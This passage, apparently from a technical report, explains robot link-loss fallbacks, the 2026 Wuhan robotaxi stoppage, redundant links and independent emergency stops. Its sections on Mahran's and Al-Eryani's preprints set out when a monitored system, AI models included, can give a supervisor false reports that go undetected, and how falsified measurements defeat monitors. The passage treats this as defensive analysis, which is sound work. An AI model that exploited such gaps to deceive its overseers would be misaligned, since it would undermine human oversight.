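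The operators were mostly engineers who knew their robots well, and the best teams practiced extensively. MARBLE rehearsed entire missions in mines, buildings and parking garages. A company with hundreds of remote agents can't expect the same knowledge from each of them, so the competitions probably show what well-prepared people can do rather than what a typical control room would achieve. But both competitions also put operators under unusual time pressure, and they might have avoided some errors in a calmer setting.

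Mistakes also had minor consequences. Nobody else was on the course, and a robot could normally stop for as long as necessary without endangering anyone. MARBLE had lost two of its four robots by minute 40 and still came third. Sixteen of its 34 reports failed to score, mostly because the position was wrong, and each failure used up only one of the 40 permitted attempts. This was a sensible strategy for a search, but a remote agent who was wrong that often about whether a road was clear would be dangerous. A competition that measured safety would have to count unnoticed hazards and subtract points for risky decisions that happened to turn out well.

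The robots are also dated. In 2015, IHMC needed careful teleoperation to attempt eight tasks in an hour. Its 2026 account describes a newer humanoid, Alex, that goes through doors and sorts objects at several workstations automatically, in tens of seconds and with little attention from its operator. MARBLE's supervisor might not have to steer a current robot through fog or down stairs. But the evidence for Alex comes from its developers' own demonstrations, and they didn't test it over a restricted link.

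No controlled experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated either competition's conditions with current robots. Varga and Haidegger's wire-loop test used only one fast link. A useful experiment would have the same operators supervise the same robots over several different links, with moving hazards that the robots don't always recognize. It could measure how many of these hazards the operators catch in time as the link gets worse, which neither competition recorded.

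Until someone runs such an experiment, the competitions are better evidence about how to divide work between people and robots than about safety. A person could help a great deal by looking at a few low-quality pictures and making an occasional decision, as long as the robot controlled its own movement and the surroundings stayed still. Steering failed when contact became intermittent, and even a working link didn't help when the supervisor was busy with another robot. More capable robots will need less steering, but one person will still have to divide limited attention among them.

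## What should a robot do when the link fails?

A robot that loses its link should go to the safest state it can reach without help, which depends on where it is. In the Subterranean Challenge, robots could keep exploring without contact because nobody else was on the course. A delivery robot can usually stop on the sidewalk, but if it stops in the middle of a road it becomes an obstacle, and an airplane can't stop in flight. Designers therefore have to decide in advance how long the robot waits before it treats the link as lost, and what it does then.

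### Heartbeats and timeouts

A supervisor who is satisfied with a robot's progress may send nothing for minutes, so the robot can't conclude from silence alone that the link has failed. The two ends therefore exchange heartbeats, small messages sent at regular intervals. Each heartbeat that arrives restarts a timer. If the timer reaches a set limit, called the timeout, the receiver treats the link as lost. Ten 50-byte heartbeats per second use only 0.004 megabits per second.

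Both ends need a timer, because a link can fail in one direction and still work in the other. If the uplink fails, the operator still sees live video and may not realize that the stop button no longer works. If the downlink fails, a screen without a timer may keep showing the last status it received. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported a similar fault in Wuhan, China, where passengers' phones showed their trips as normal while their robotaxis were stopped on an expressway.

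A heartbeat also proves only that its sender is working. If a server sends it, it shows that the server and the network are running, but not that anyone is at the desk. In Waymo's account of the San Francisco blackout, the cars were waiting for busy agents, so a server's heartbeat would not have signaled a problem. A heartbeat can confirm that a person is present only if it depends on something the person does, such as holding down a switch.

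The timeout is a compromise between false stops and unsupervised movement. At 10 meters per second, a two-second timeout lets a vehicle travel 20 meters before it reacts, and firm braking adds about eight more. A shorter timeout reduces this distance, but the robot also reacts to brief gaps in the link that would have ended on their own.

Mobile networks tend to lose packets in runs, so designers have to measure how long the gaps last on the actual route. If heartbeats were lost independently, a short timeout would be enough. With ten heartbeats per second and a 5% chance of losing each, a robot that stopped after two missing heartbeats in a row would stop about 85 times per hour, while one that waited for five would stop about once in 94 hours. The table uses invented figures for one robot's ten-hour day.

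| Timeout | Distance at 1.5 m/s | Distance at 10 m/s | Gaps longer than the timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 0.3 m | 2 m | 60 |
| 0.5 s | 0.75 m | 5 m | 25 |
| 2 s | 3 m | 20 m | 4 |
| 10 s | 15 m | 100 m | 1 |

With a two-second timeout, a fleet of 1,000 such robots would make 4,000 stops a day because of gaps in the network. At walking pace on a sidewalk, a half-second timeout causes some delay but little danger. On a fast road, each unnecessary stop could cause a rear-end collision.

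Slowing in stages eases the compromise between stopping quickly and tolerating brief dropouts. Suppose a vehicle is moving at 10 meters per second when it receives its last heartbeat. Half a second later it starts slowing by 2 meters per second each second, and two seconds after the last heartbeat it brakes firmly. It stops about 22 meters from the point of last contact, compared with 28 if it had kept its speed until the firm braking began. If the heartbeat returns after one second, the vehicle has slowed only to 9 meters per second.

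The right timeout also depends on the human's role. In teleoperation, the robot has to react within a fraction of a second, because nobody is steering once the link has failed. Under remote assistance, it may be able to keep working for minutes before it needs an answer from the human.

### Fallback actions and their hazards

When the timer runs out, the robot carries out its fallback action. Each of the six common actions can be safe in one place and dangerous in another.

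| Fallback action | Safe when | Creates the hazard when |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The robot is stable and out of others' way | It stands in a traffic lane, on a rail crossing or in front of a fire station |
| Pull aside | A free space is within reach and the robot can check the way there | The robot misjudges what is around it, or the space is a bus stop or bike lane |
| Return | The way back is known, still open and within battery range | People or vehicles have moved onto the route, or the robot has lost its position |
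| Hold position | A drone or submersible has energy to spare and nothing is approaching | The battery runs down or wind and current push it away |
| Continue the last approved task | The approval is still valid and the robot can handle the rest alone | The scene has changed since the human approved the task |
| Seek contact | The robot can safely move or switch equipment to find a signal | The outage covers the whole area, so the robot travels for nothing |

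Holding position differs from stopping because it uses energy. If a drone is three kilometers from home and flies at 10 meters per second, it needs five minutes to return. With 20 minutes of battery left and a five-minute reserve, it can hover for ten minutes waiting for the link to come back before it has to leave.

The best response to a lost link can change within seconds. Suppose a delivery robot loses its link three meters into a ten-meter crossing. At 1.5 meters per second, it could back out in two seconds or finish in just under five. If it stops, it stands in the road until the link returns or somebody carries it away. Finishing is usually best if its own sensors show no vehicle coming, but two seconds earlier, at the curb, waiting would have been better. The robot therefore has to update its fallback as it moves, and it shouldn't start a crossing it couldn't finish alone.

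### The minimal risk condition

The aim of a fallback for an automated road vehicle is called a minimal risk condition. SAE International, which defines the levels of driving automation, describes this in its standard J3016 as a "stable, stopped condition". A person or the automated system brings the vehicle to this condition to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip can't or shouldn't continue. Under the standard, the vehicle can stop in its current path, move out of active traffic, or return to the depot.

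"Minimal" risk means the lowest risk the situation allows, which may still be high. A vehicle whose brakes are failing may have no better option than to stop where it is. If the same vehicle has lost only its link, it can probably still steer to the shoulder, so a stop in the middle lane would meet the description of a stable, stopped condition without being the lowest risk available. Moving aside isn't always safer, though. In October 2023, the Cruise car dragged the pedestrian under it while trying to pull over.

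### A fallback controller step by step

*Robust Vision-based Goal-Reaching Control for Mobile Robots Using a Hierarchical Learning Framework* (2026) describes a controller that falls back in stages when a robot nears the edge of its permitted area or loses track of its position. Heydari Shahna, Mustalahti and Mattila tested it outdoors with a 6,000-kilogram wheeled robot on asphalt and loose soil. The controller doesn't monitor a link to a human, but a missing heartbeat could trigger the same sequence.

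1. **Run.** The robot drives toward its goal at up to 0.25 meters per second. Every 0.05 seconds, the safety software compares its position with a circle around the route. The center lies halfway between start and goal, and the radius is half the distance between them plus a margin.
2. **Warning.** If the robot's distance from the center reaches 85% of the radius, the software lowers its speed.
3. **Brake.** The robot slows to a halt if it comes within ten centimeters of the circle's edge. It also brakes if its estimated position jumps by more than ten centimeters, if its heading jumps by more than about six degrees, or if no position data arrive for half a second.
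4. **Safe-return.** After braking, the software replaces the goal with a predefined inspection site, and the robot drives there. It doesn't resume its earlier job by itself.

For example, if start and goal are ten meters apart and the margin is one meter, the radius is six meters. The Warning mode begins 5.1 meters from the center and the Brake mode at 5.9.

The half-second limit on missing position data works like a heartbeat timeout. At full speed, the robot travels 12.5 centimeters before it reacts and another 31 centimeters while braking. These settings suit only a slow machine, because a vehicle moving at 10 meters per second would need 500 meters to stop at the same gentle deceleration. Heydari Shahna and colleagues note that the thresholds need retuning for every new platform.

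They also prove that the robot can't cross the edge unnoticed between two checks. At its full speed of 0.25 meters per second, it moves just over one centimeter in that interval, well within the ten-centimeter band. But it needs 31 centimeters to stop from that speed, so it would overshoot the band. It can stop within ten centimeters only from about 0.14 meters per second or less, so the earlier slowdown in the Warning mode is essential.

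If a link or sensor keeps failing and recovering, a robot that resumes automatically would start and stop repeatedly. Requiring a person to release the robot prevents this. That takes little effort for one robot at an inspection site, but a hundred robots in traffic would need a hundred releases.

In two trials, Heydari Shahna and colleagues injected a fault into the position signal. Both times the robot braked and returned to its starting point, about 18 meters away. By the robot's own estimate, it ended within a centimeter of the target, but a separate assessment of the camera system had found an average error of about half a meter. The test area contained no obstacles, and they don't claim that the controller is safe under all faults. If the robot had permanently lost its position, it could not have navigated back, and its only fallback would have been to halt.

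### Aircraft and spacecraft

Aircraft have lost-link procedures because many of them cannot stop in midair. Typically, the aircraft flies itself to a point its crew chose before takeoff, circles there while waiting for the link to return, and lands if it doesn't. A predictable route matters as much as a short one, since air traffic controllers need to know where the aircraft will go to keep other aircraft away.

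On August 2, 2010, a US Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout unmanned helicopter lost its link during a test flight from southern Maryland. It failed to follow its programmed lost-link procedure and flew about 23 miles toward Washington, entering restricted airspace and coming within about 40 miles of the city. Operators regained contact through another ground station and brought it back. The Navy attributed the missed procedure to a software fault.

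The lost link was an ordinary event that the designers had foreseen. It became dangerous because the fallback also failed when nobody on the ground could correct it. Fallback software runs rarely, so normal flights reveal few of its faults. Engineers have to cut the link deliberately, in different phases of flight, to find out whether the aircraft does what they expect.

Spacecraft far from Earth can wait longer before responding to a lost link. Many carry a command-loss timer, which restarts whenever a command arrives. If it runs out, often after days, the spacecraft tries other ways to regain contact in case its receiving equipment is faulty. It may switch to a spare receiver or another antenna, or turn toward Earth. Voyager 2's timer was set to seven days, compared with the wheeled robot's half-second limit. It could wait that long because it was coasting through empty space.

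Even a timer that waits a week can cause a false alarm. Voyager 2 was set to switch to its backup receiver if it received no command for seven days. In April 1978, controllers had sent none for that long, so it switched although the main receiver was working. The backup had a fault and could not follow changes in the signal's frequency. The timer later switched the spacecraft back to the main receiver, which soon failed completely. Controllers had to wait another week for the timer to select the backup again, and they learned to transmit at exactly the frequency it could receive. The timer had caused an unnecessary switch, but it also saved the mission, because no command from Earth could have switched the spacecraft to the backup after the main receiver failed.

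A robotaxi could also try other equipment, and a second network might reach it when the first can't. But a car in traffic has only seconds, rather than the weeks Voyager 2 had, so it has to get out of the way while it looks for a connection.

### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of March 31, 2026, about 100 driverless taxis stopped on the roads of Wuhan. They belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The police gave "system malfunction" as a preliminary explanation and reported no injuries.

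The number of stranded cars is uncertain. Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* gives the police figure of more than 100, while Carscoops (2026) puts it as high as 200. Baidu had hundreds of robotaxis in the city, so the rest may have kept driving or been parked where nobody needed to report them.

The stoppage was dangerous because some cars stopped in the middle lanes of ring roads, which are elevated roads without traffic lights. A driver approaching at 50 mph needs about 75 meters to stop, assuming the same reaction time and braking as in the earlier examples. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article that appeared on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 100 days later, reports several rear-end collisions. Passengers could open the doors, but many were afraid to step out between moving vehicles. Some stayed inside for nearly two hours, according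 to a Reuters report carried by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

Help was also slow to arrive. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), citing a Chinese newspaper, describes a car in which an on-screen message said staff would arrive within five minutes. When nobody had come after ten, the passenger pressed the emergency button, and an agent answered within seconds. HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？* describes another passenger who couldn't get through at all from an elevated road where trucks were passing on both sides. After nearly two hours, his car drove itself to the shoulder, but he didn't dare get out until police and a company driver reached him at about 11 p.m.

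### Two explanations of the cause

No official final finding on the cause appears to have been published. 凤凰网 reports, without naming a source, that communication was interrupted between the cars and Baidu's cloud platform, the remote servers that support the fleet. It says the interruption triggered a "minimal risk strategy" that made the cars stop where they were. Customer service also told passengers that the network was at fault, but agents handling many calls may know little about the cause.

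If the cloud explanation is right, the fault was probably in the servers rather than the mobile network. At least one passenger reached an agent from inside a stopped car, so that car apparently still had mobile coverage. A car can lose its supervisor while its radio still works, so measuring signal strength alone would not have revealed the fault.

The other explanation, from an unnamed source cited by Carscoops, is that Baidu's engineers ordered the cars to stop and collect data on the spot. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, a Taiwanese report that refers to Nikkei Asia and Reuters, describes this as the preliminary result of the investigation and says the final report was due by the end of May. If so, the link was working and delivered a harmful command to many cars at once.

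Neither account is confirmed. The one about the engineers reportedly comes from the investigation, which would give it more weight if the unnamed sources are right. Two passengers' descriptions fit a gradual failure somewhat better, since one car was sluggish from the start and another gave warnings of a problem for more than ten minutes before it stopped. FintecDaily reported in September that Baidu still hadn't disclosed the cause, although the city's transport authority had promised in April to publish its findings.

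The right fix depends on which explanation is correct. If the cars lost contact with the cloud, they needed a better fallback. If engineers ordered the stop, Baidu needed to limit how many cars one command can reach and to have the cars treat ordinary stop commands differently from emergency ones. An emergency stop has to take effect at once, but a stop to collect data can wait until the car has reached the shoulder. In both cases, the fact that one car moved aside after two hours suggests that at least some of the fleet could have left the traffic lanes much earlier. It isn't known whether that car acted alone or had help from a remote operator.

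Baidu suspended the service in Wuhan on April 1. Regulators then stopped issuing new permits, which prevented companies from adding robotaxis or expanding to new cities, according to unnamed people cited in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (2026) reported that authorizations were in force again by July 23. The cars returned to three Wuhan districts in early August, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Later that month, the service's terms of use listed network faults and interrupted communication among the risks that passengers accept when they order a car.

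### The Cruise stoppage of August 2023

A smaller stoppage in San Francisco had raised similar questions. On the night of August 11, 2023, about ten Cruise robotaxis stopped in the North Beach neighborhood and blocked traffic for roughly 15 minutes. The California Public Utilities Commission had voted the day before to let the company expand its paid service. Cruise said that a large event, the Outside Lands music festival in Golden Gate Park, had overloaded the wireless network and delayed its connection to the cars.

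This is the company's explanation, and no published network measurements appear to confirm it. The festival was several miles from North Beach, so the two places would normally use different radio masts. Congestion could still have spread through equipment the masts share, or through festivalgoers who had moved on to North Beach. Cruise's statement also doesn't establish what the cars were waiting for. They might have missed heartbeat signals and started a fallback, or needed an answer that arrived late.

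If the explanation is correct, the failure was predictable, because the festival takes place every summer and crowds regularly slow mobile networks. Cruise could have kept its cars out of crowded areas that night or run fewer of them. It could also have treated a slow connection as an early warning and had the cars park while they could still receive help.

### When a whole fleet falls back together

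HK01, citing the Chinese news site The Paper, quotes an industry insider as saying that the Wuhan cars probably stopped because of a safety self-check, a deliberate strategy for protecting passengers. FintecDaily objects that a collective stop harms public order. Both can be right, since stopping may be reasonable for each car and still endanger a city when a hundred cars do it together.

Suppose each of 1,000 cars loses its link once in a ten-hour day and stops for six minutes. If the failures are independent, about ten cars are stopped at any moment, scattered across the city, and other drivers go around them. If a cloud failure instead stops all the cars for the same six minutes once a day, 1,000 cars are stopped at once, some of them side by side. Each car is stopped for the same amount of time in both cases, so a safety analysis of a single car would give the same result.

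People who could help also become scarce when many cars stop at once. If a crew needs 20 minutes to reach and move a car, ten crews would need more than three hours to move 100 cars. Traffic jams around the stopped cars would slow the crews further. A message that staff will arrive within five minutes is reasonable for one breakdown but almost certainly wrong during a mass failure.

Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) says that centralized cloud systems make robotaxis vulnerable to such shutdowns and that there is no clear plan for when many cars stop at once. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) suggests that system-wide failures may be harder for operators than isolated accidents. The San Francisco blackout supports this, although a lost link may not have caused the failure there.

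Other fallback actions also cause problems when a whole fleet takes them at once. Cars that all pull over compete for the same stretch of shoulder, and drones that all return need the same landing pad. If 1,000 cars try to reconnect every second, they can overwhelm a recovering server that handles 50 requests per second. Engineers can prevent this by making each car wait a random time before trying again, since 1,000 attempts spread over a minute average about 17 per second. Random delays don't help with stopping, because the stopped cars remain in the road.

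A better fallback for a fleet is to let each car drive on until it can stop without blocking anyone. 凤凰网 reports that China's draft safety standard would require cars to handle such a failure with their own systems. While a car drives on, nobody can help it. In the earlier example, each car needed help about once every 30 minutes. If the nearest suitable place is five minutes away and requests come at random, about 85 of 100 cars would get there without needing help. The other 15 would have to stop on the way and block their lanes, which is still a serious problem, but ten crews could clear them in 40 minutes.

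That calculation assumes the cars recognize when they need help, which they don't always do. It also assumes the roads are otherwise normal, but an earthquake or a large power cut could break the link and change road conditions at the same time. More cars would then need help, so the company would have to choose closer stopping places in advance and accept that some of them are less convenient for other traffic.

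Companies can test part of this without blocking a city's traffic. They can cut the link to a few real cars on quiet roads and check where each one goes. Then they can use recorded positions to simulate the whole fleet losing its link at different times of day, and count how many cars would end up in traffic lanes, on emergency routes or in each other's way. Recordings from an evening in Wuhan would be a good place to start, since they would show how many of the stopped cars had a shoulder within reach.

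## Why does a supervisor need an independent link?

A supervisor needs an independent link because the main link to the robot may fail, or may keep working while it carries false information. An independent link is a second path for observing or stopping the robot that shares no point of failure or control with the first. A second mobile connection can help when the first drops out, but if the robot's main computer writes the messages for both connections, they will carry the same mistakes.

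### How much a second link adds

A link that is down 1% of the time is down for about 88 hours a year. If a second link is equally reliable and fails independently, both are down at once for 1% of 1% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year.

Real links rarely fail independently. Suppose a tenth of each link's downtime comes from causes that disable the other link too. These common-cause failures leave the robot with no link for 8.8 hours a year. Each link is also down 0.9% of the time because of its own faults, and these outages overlap by chance for another 43 minutes a year. The total is about 9.5 hours, almost eleven times as long as with fully independent links.

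| Arrangement | Time per year without any link |
|---|---|
| One link, down 1% of the time | 88 hours |
| Two such links, fully independent | 53 minutes |
| Two such links, a tenth of the downtime shared | 9.5 hours |
| Three such links, a tenth of the downtime shared by all | 8.8 hours |
| Two such links, a twentieth of the downtime shared | 5.2 hours |
| One such link and an independent one that is down 10% of the time | 8.8 hours |

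Adding a third link saves less than an hour because it doesn't reduce the shared causes, while halving those causes saves more than four hours. A poor backup can also be as useful as a good one if it is independent of the first link. In the last row, the second link is ten times less reliable than the first, yet the pair does slightly better than two good links that share a tenth of their downtime.

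A company can check whether its links fail from shared causes by measuring how often the second was down while the first was down. In this example, the second link would be down for about 1% of the first link's downtime if the two were independent, and about 11% if a tenth of each link's downtime came from shared causes. A few months of records may miss the worst shared causes, such as a citywide power cut.

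A backup link also has to take over quickly enough. If the robot needs two seconds to notice a failure and switch, the second link doesn't help with one-second gaps. Sending important messages over both links all the time avoids the need to switch. The NimbRo team did this with arm commands in the avatar competition, using two Wi-Fi bands. This protected against lost packets but not against a fault in the robot's computer.

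### What supposedly separate links share

Two links can come from different companies and still depend on the same equipment.

| Shared part | How one event can disable both links |
|---|---|
| Radio mast | Two mobile operators have antennas on the same mast, and it catches fire |
| Power | A long power cut drains the backup batteries of both networks |
| Software | Both modems install the same faulty update |
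| Cloud account | Both connections end at the same server or need the same login, which expires |
| The robot's own computer | It prepares the messages for both links, and it freezes |

If a cloud failure caused the Wuhan stoppage, which is unconfirmed, a second mobile network would have connected the stranded taxis to the same failed servers. High demand can also disrupt two services at once, as it did with Waymo's remote assistance and hotline during the San Francisco blackout.

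The same problem affects backup systems inside a vehicle. In *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*, Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018) argue that duplicating a car's main driving system may keep it running more of the time but doesn't show that it is safe. Both copies can fail from a common cause, and if two different systems disagree, the car still needs a way to choose between them. They propose a simpler backup system of a different design, but even this doesn't guarantee independence. They cite aviation guidance against relying mainly on separately written versions of a program to make software reliable, because the benefit is very hard to quantify.

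### A working link with false information

The Stuxnet worm showed that a control room can receive normal readings while a machine is being destroyed. The worm infected industrial controllers and changed the frequency that sets the speed of motors. *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) reports that one motor normally ran between 807 and 1,210 hertz, and that the worm drove it to 1,410 hertz and then to 2. Operators saw nothing wrong because the readings appeared to come from a healthy controller. A second cable from the same controller would have carried the same false readings, but a separate speed sensor on the motor could have exposed them.

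This can happen without an attacker. *False Navigation Data Caused Global Hawk to Nosedive, Break Apart* (2018) describes the loss of a large US Air Force surveillance drone in California. One of its navigation units supplied false data, and the drone dived and broke up. The ground crew briefly received data showing the dive, but by then the link was failing too.

A supervisor who can track a robot independently can't necessarily intervene. In August 2011, a controller in California lost all sensor and control links to a Global Hawk drone over Afghanistan. Investigators learned from radar tracks that it kept flying until turbulence upset it and it fell from 51,000 feet, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Questions Remain over Cause of Global Hawk Crash*. Nobody could use the radar to steer the drone after the links failed.

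### Which false reports can go unnoticed?

A supervisor can catch a false report only if something outside the robot's control contradicts it. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, works out exactly when this is possible. The preprint, published in October 2026, is mainly about testing AI models, where the sources of information include a model's answers, its written reasoning and system logs. Its definitions also apply to a robot and its sensors:

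- A **channel** gives the supervisor a reading of the situation.
- A channel's **partition** sorts all possible situations into groups that it can't tell apart. A sensor that reads only "moving" or "not moving" sorts them into two groups.
- The **join** of several partitions is what the channels can distinguish together. Two situations stay in the same group only if every channel reads them alike.
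- The robot **controls** a channel if it can make it show any reading, while the other channels keep showing their true readings.
- The supervisor **checks consistency** by accepting a set of readings only if some possible situation would produce all of them.

Under these definitions, a robot can pass off its real situation as another exactly when the two situations give the same readings on every channel it doesn't control and different readings on the channel it does. The supervisor gets true readings from the channels the robot doesn't control, so any situation the supervisor accepts must match those readings. If the two situations also gave the same reading on the robot's channel, the supervisor couldn't tell them apart even from an honest report.

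Suppose a delivery robot has stopped two meters into the road, but its main software reports that it is waiting at the curb. The supervisor also receives readings from two sensors that the software can't influence.

| Channel | Robot at the curb | Robot two meters into the road | Tells them apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position report from the main software | "At curb" | "In road" | Yes, but the software can send either |
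| Separate satellite tracker, accurate to five meters | Same street corner | Same street corner | No |
| Separate wheel sensor | Not moving | Not moving | No |

The false report fits both of the other readings, so the supervisor has no reason to doubt it. A tracker accurate to half a meter or a camera on a nearby lamp post would show that the report was false. If the robot were driving instead of standing, the wheel sensor would already contradict a report that it was waiting.

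The same reasoning applies whether the report is false because the main software has been hacked or because it has mistaken the road for the sidewalk.

A new channel adds to the supervisor's knowledge only if it lets the supervisor tell apart two situations that look the same through the existing channels. Sending the software's report over a second network doesn't do this, though the report may still get through when the first network is down. Asking the software to explain its report doesn't do it either. Mahran makes the same point about AI models, whose explanations come through a channel they control.

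The result depends on the strong assumptions that readings are exact, that the channels outside the robot's control are always right, and that someone or something compares all the readings. Real sensors are noisy, and Mahran leaves open whether the result extends to channels that distinguish situations only roughly. A contradiction between readings also doesn't show which one is false.

### How many false readings can a monitor tolerate?

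*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026), another October preprint, drops the assumption that some sensors are always right. It considers a complex controller, a simple backup and a monitor that switches to the backup when the system nears a dangerous state. An attacker can falsify up to *q* of the monitor's measurements, and the monitor doesn't know which ones.

The monitor can then guarantee safety without switching needlessly if and only if

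**it could still work out the safety-relevant quantity after losing any 2q of its measurements.**

For example, suppose several identical sensors measure a robot's distance from the road, and one of them may be false. With two sensors, one might read 3 meters and the other 0.2, and the monitor couldn't tell which was right. Removing both would leave it with no readings, so the condition fails. With three sensors, the two true ones agree, so the monitor can reject the false one. Tolerating two false sensors takes five. The monitor needs more than twice as many sensors as may be false because, when readings conflict, it can identify the true ones only if they are in the majority.

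The monitor can calculate some quantities instead of measuring them directly, such as speed from successive positions, and it needs to recover only what matters for safety. If the only danger is entering the road, the sensors' readings of how far the robot has driven along the sidewalk don't have to match.

It also helps to know which measurements an attacker can't reach. Al-Eryani simulated six neighboring cells of a mobile network at risk of overload. An attacker could manipulate the six measurements that came from phones, but not those from counters inside the base stations. With two counters, the monitor could tolerate one false phone measurement. With three, it could tolerate all six being false, because the counters alone were enough to determine the load.

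In another simulation, the attacker falsified more measurements than the monitor could tolerate. A monitor that acted on the attacker's preferred explanation never switched, and the load reached 53 times the safe limit. A more cautious monitor, which assumed the worst state that fitted the readings, switched in time, and the load peaked at 58% of the limit. But even the cautious monitor switched too late, two steps after the load had passed the limit, when it acted on its last estimate without projecting it forward to the present.

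However, if the system switches to its backup cautiously, an attacker can trigger the switch at will by driving the system close to the limit. The resulting unnecessary stops are a nuisance, but for a robot on a sidewalk they are usually better than the risk of an unnoticed accident.

Al-Eryani also tested a monitor that read only messages from five software agents and judged each agent by how well it agreed with the others. All five accurately reported what their falsified measurements implied. Their reports agreed reasonably well, and the monitor did not detect that the system had left its safe range. A fleet that checks each robot's report against those of its neighbors could fail in the same way if all the robots relied on the same faulty map.

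The proofs require a simplified linear model and a fixed set of false measurements. The main theorem also assumes no measurement noise and an immediate switch to the backup, although a later one allows limited noise. The backup must be strong enough to recover from any state in which it takes over. Al-Eryani advises readers to rely on the mechanisms more than on the exact numbers, which come from small simulated networks. Neither this preprint nor Mahran's includes an experiment with a robot. Both support giving the supervisor a few measurements that the main software can't alter, chosen so that they reveal the most important dangers by themselves.

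### Emergency stops that bypass the main software

An emergency stop is the simplest independent link. On many industrial machines, a red button opens a circuit that supplies the motors or holds the brakes off. The circuit normally carries current, so a broken wire also stops the machine.

A command from a remote stop button may pass through the company's server, the mobile network, and the robot's modem, operating system and driving software before it reaches the motors. If the driving software has frozen, it can't carry out the command. If an attacker controls the software, it may ignore the command and falsely report that the robot has stopped. Tesla's rule is that the automated system must grant access. That may be sensible for remote steering, but a stop command that needed the same permission could fail exactly when the automated system was at fault.

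In a more independent design, a separate radio receiver with its own battery controls a relay, an electrically operated switch. The relay cuts power to the motors, and springs apply the brakes. The driving software can detect this but cannot prevent it.

One type of radio stop waits for a stop command, so a robot behind a concrete wall may keep moving because the command never arrives. The other type stops the robot when the heartbeat signal is lost, which is safer if the link fails but causes more false stops. An attacker who jams the radio can disable the first type and trigger the second.

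A stop that nobody uses can also break without anyone noticing. Suppose a receiver fails once in 1,000 days on average. With a test every 30 days, a failure goes undetected for 15 days on average, so the stop is not working about 1.5% of the time. A daily test reduces this to 0.05%. Pressing the button at the start of each shift may therefore help more than buying a better receiver.

Some aircraft and rockets carry a flight termination system. If one strays from its permitted area, a safety officer on the ground can sacrifice it to protect people elsewhere, by sending a command that shuts down the engine, forces the vehicle into a dive or destroys it. The command has to work even if the flight computer has failed, so designers typically give the system its own receivers and power supply.

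### The Simplex architecture

A person may notice the danger too late, or have no working link at all. The Simplex architecture therefore puts an independent check on board the machine. A complex controller does the normal work, a simple safety controller can keep the machine safe, and a decision module chooses which controller to use. Engineers need to verify only the safety controller and the decision module, which are small enough to check thoroughly.

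Early versions ran all three parts as programs on one computer. A fault in the operating system could then disable the safety controller together with the complex one. Later designs moved the safety controller and decision module to separate hardware. Mohan and colleagues built a version of this to protect machines from malware and tested it on an inverted pendulum mounted on a motorized cart. It worked as follows:

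1. A separate chip read the rod's angle and the cart's position directly from the sensors, and passed them to an ordinary computer.
2. The complex controller on that computer calculated a motor command 50 times a second.
3. The safety controller on the chip calculated its own command.
4. The decision module, also on the chip, checked whether the rod was at risk of falling or the cart of moving too far from the center of the track.
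5. It sent the complex controller's command to the motor if all was well, and the safety controller's command if not.

The complex controller had no direct connection to the motor, so malware on the computer could produce a harmful command but couldn't carry it out. The chip also timed the control program, whose normal running time varied by only about 0.6 microseconds, so extra code would usually show up as a delay. Mohan and colleagues simulated an intrusion by adding arithmetic to the program, which is much easier to detect than a skilled attack. The timing check also works only for simple, regular programs, and the software that interprets a robotaxi's camera images is far less predictable.

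The decision module also has to allow for the machine's stopping distance. If it triggers a stop only when a delivery robot's wheels reach the curb, the robot will stop in the road.

A remote supervisor's stop command can go directly to the decision module, which then switches to the safety controller without involving the main software. But the people who maintain the system can still undermine the safety controller's separation from the main software. Mohan and colleagues assume that only trusted engineers can change the protected hardware, and that nobody updates the system remotely. Robotaxi companies regularly send software updates to whole fleets. If the same update system can rewrite the safety controller, one bad update could disable both the main controller and the safety controller.

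### False stops

An independent stop can be dangerous if it responds to the wrong signal. On March 29, 1999, a Global Hawk was flying at 41,000 feet over a test range in California when it received a command to destroy itself. The command came from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, more than 250 kilometers away, where a team was testing the termination system for another flight. The drone couldn't distinguish that team's signal from its own crew's. It shut down its engine, erased classified data and set its control surfaces to spiral into the ground, according to Time's *The Pentagon Capers*. Aviation Week's *Faulty signal caused Global Hawk crash* puts the drone's value at $45 million.

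The termination system worked as designed and didn't depend on the drone's main software. The fault was in how people had allocated the radio frequencies. According to FlightGlobal, the rules required coordination only within one training area, and the two bases were in different areas. Because the drone flew so high, it could also pick up signals from much farther away than usual. The program later changed its termination method. A unique code for each drone would have prevented this kind of mix-up.

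Several stop channels can reduce false stops, depending on the rule for combining them. The figures below assume that each channel independently fails 1% of the time when needed and causes one brief false signal per robot per year.

| Rule for stopping | Stop fails when needed | False stops per robot per year |
|---|---|---|
| One channel only | 1% | 1 |
| Either of two channels | 0.01% | 2 |
| Both of two channels | 2% | Almost none |
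| Any two of three channels | 0.03% | Almost none |

With one channel per robot, a fleet of 1,000 would have about three false stops a day. The company could accept these on a sidewalk and even choose the second rule, since a missed stop there is usually worse than a false one. The two-of-three rule is more attractive on a fast road, but its advantage shrinks if the three channels share a receiver, an antenna or a code.

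### A new way in for attackers

Every extra command path gives attackers another target. In late August 2023, someone broadcast an emergency stop signal near Szczecin, Poland, and halted more than 20 trains. Traffic resumed after about two and a half hours, but further false stops followed elsewhere in the country, according to CFTS's *Unauthorized interference in railway operations causing train stoppages increases in Poland*. The railway's radio stop had no encryption and no way to check who had sent the command. Schneier's *Remotely Stopping Polish Trains* quotes a researcher's estimate that the necessary equipment costs as little as $30.

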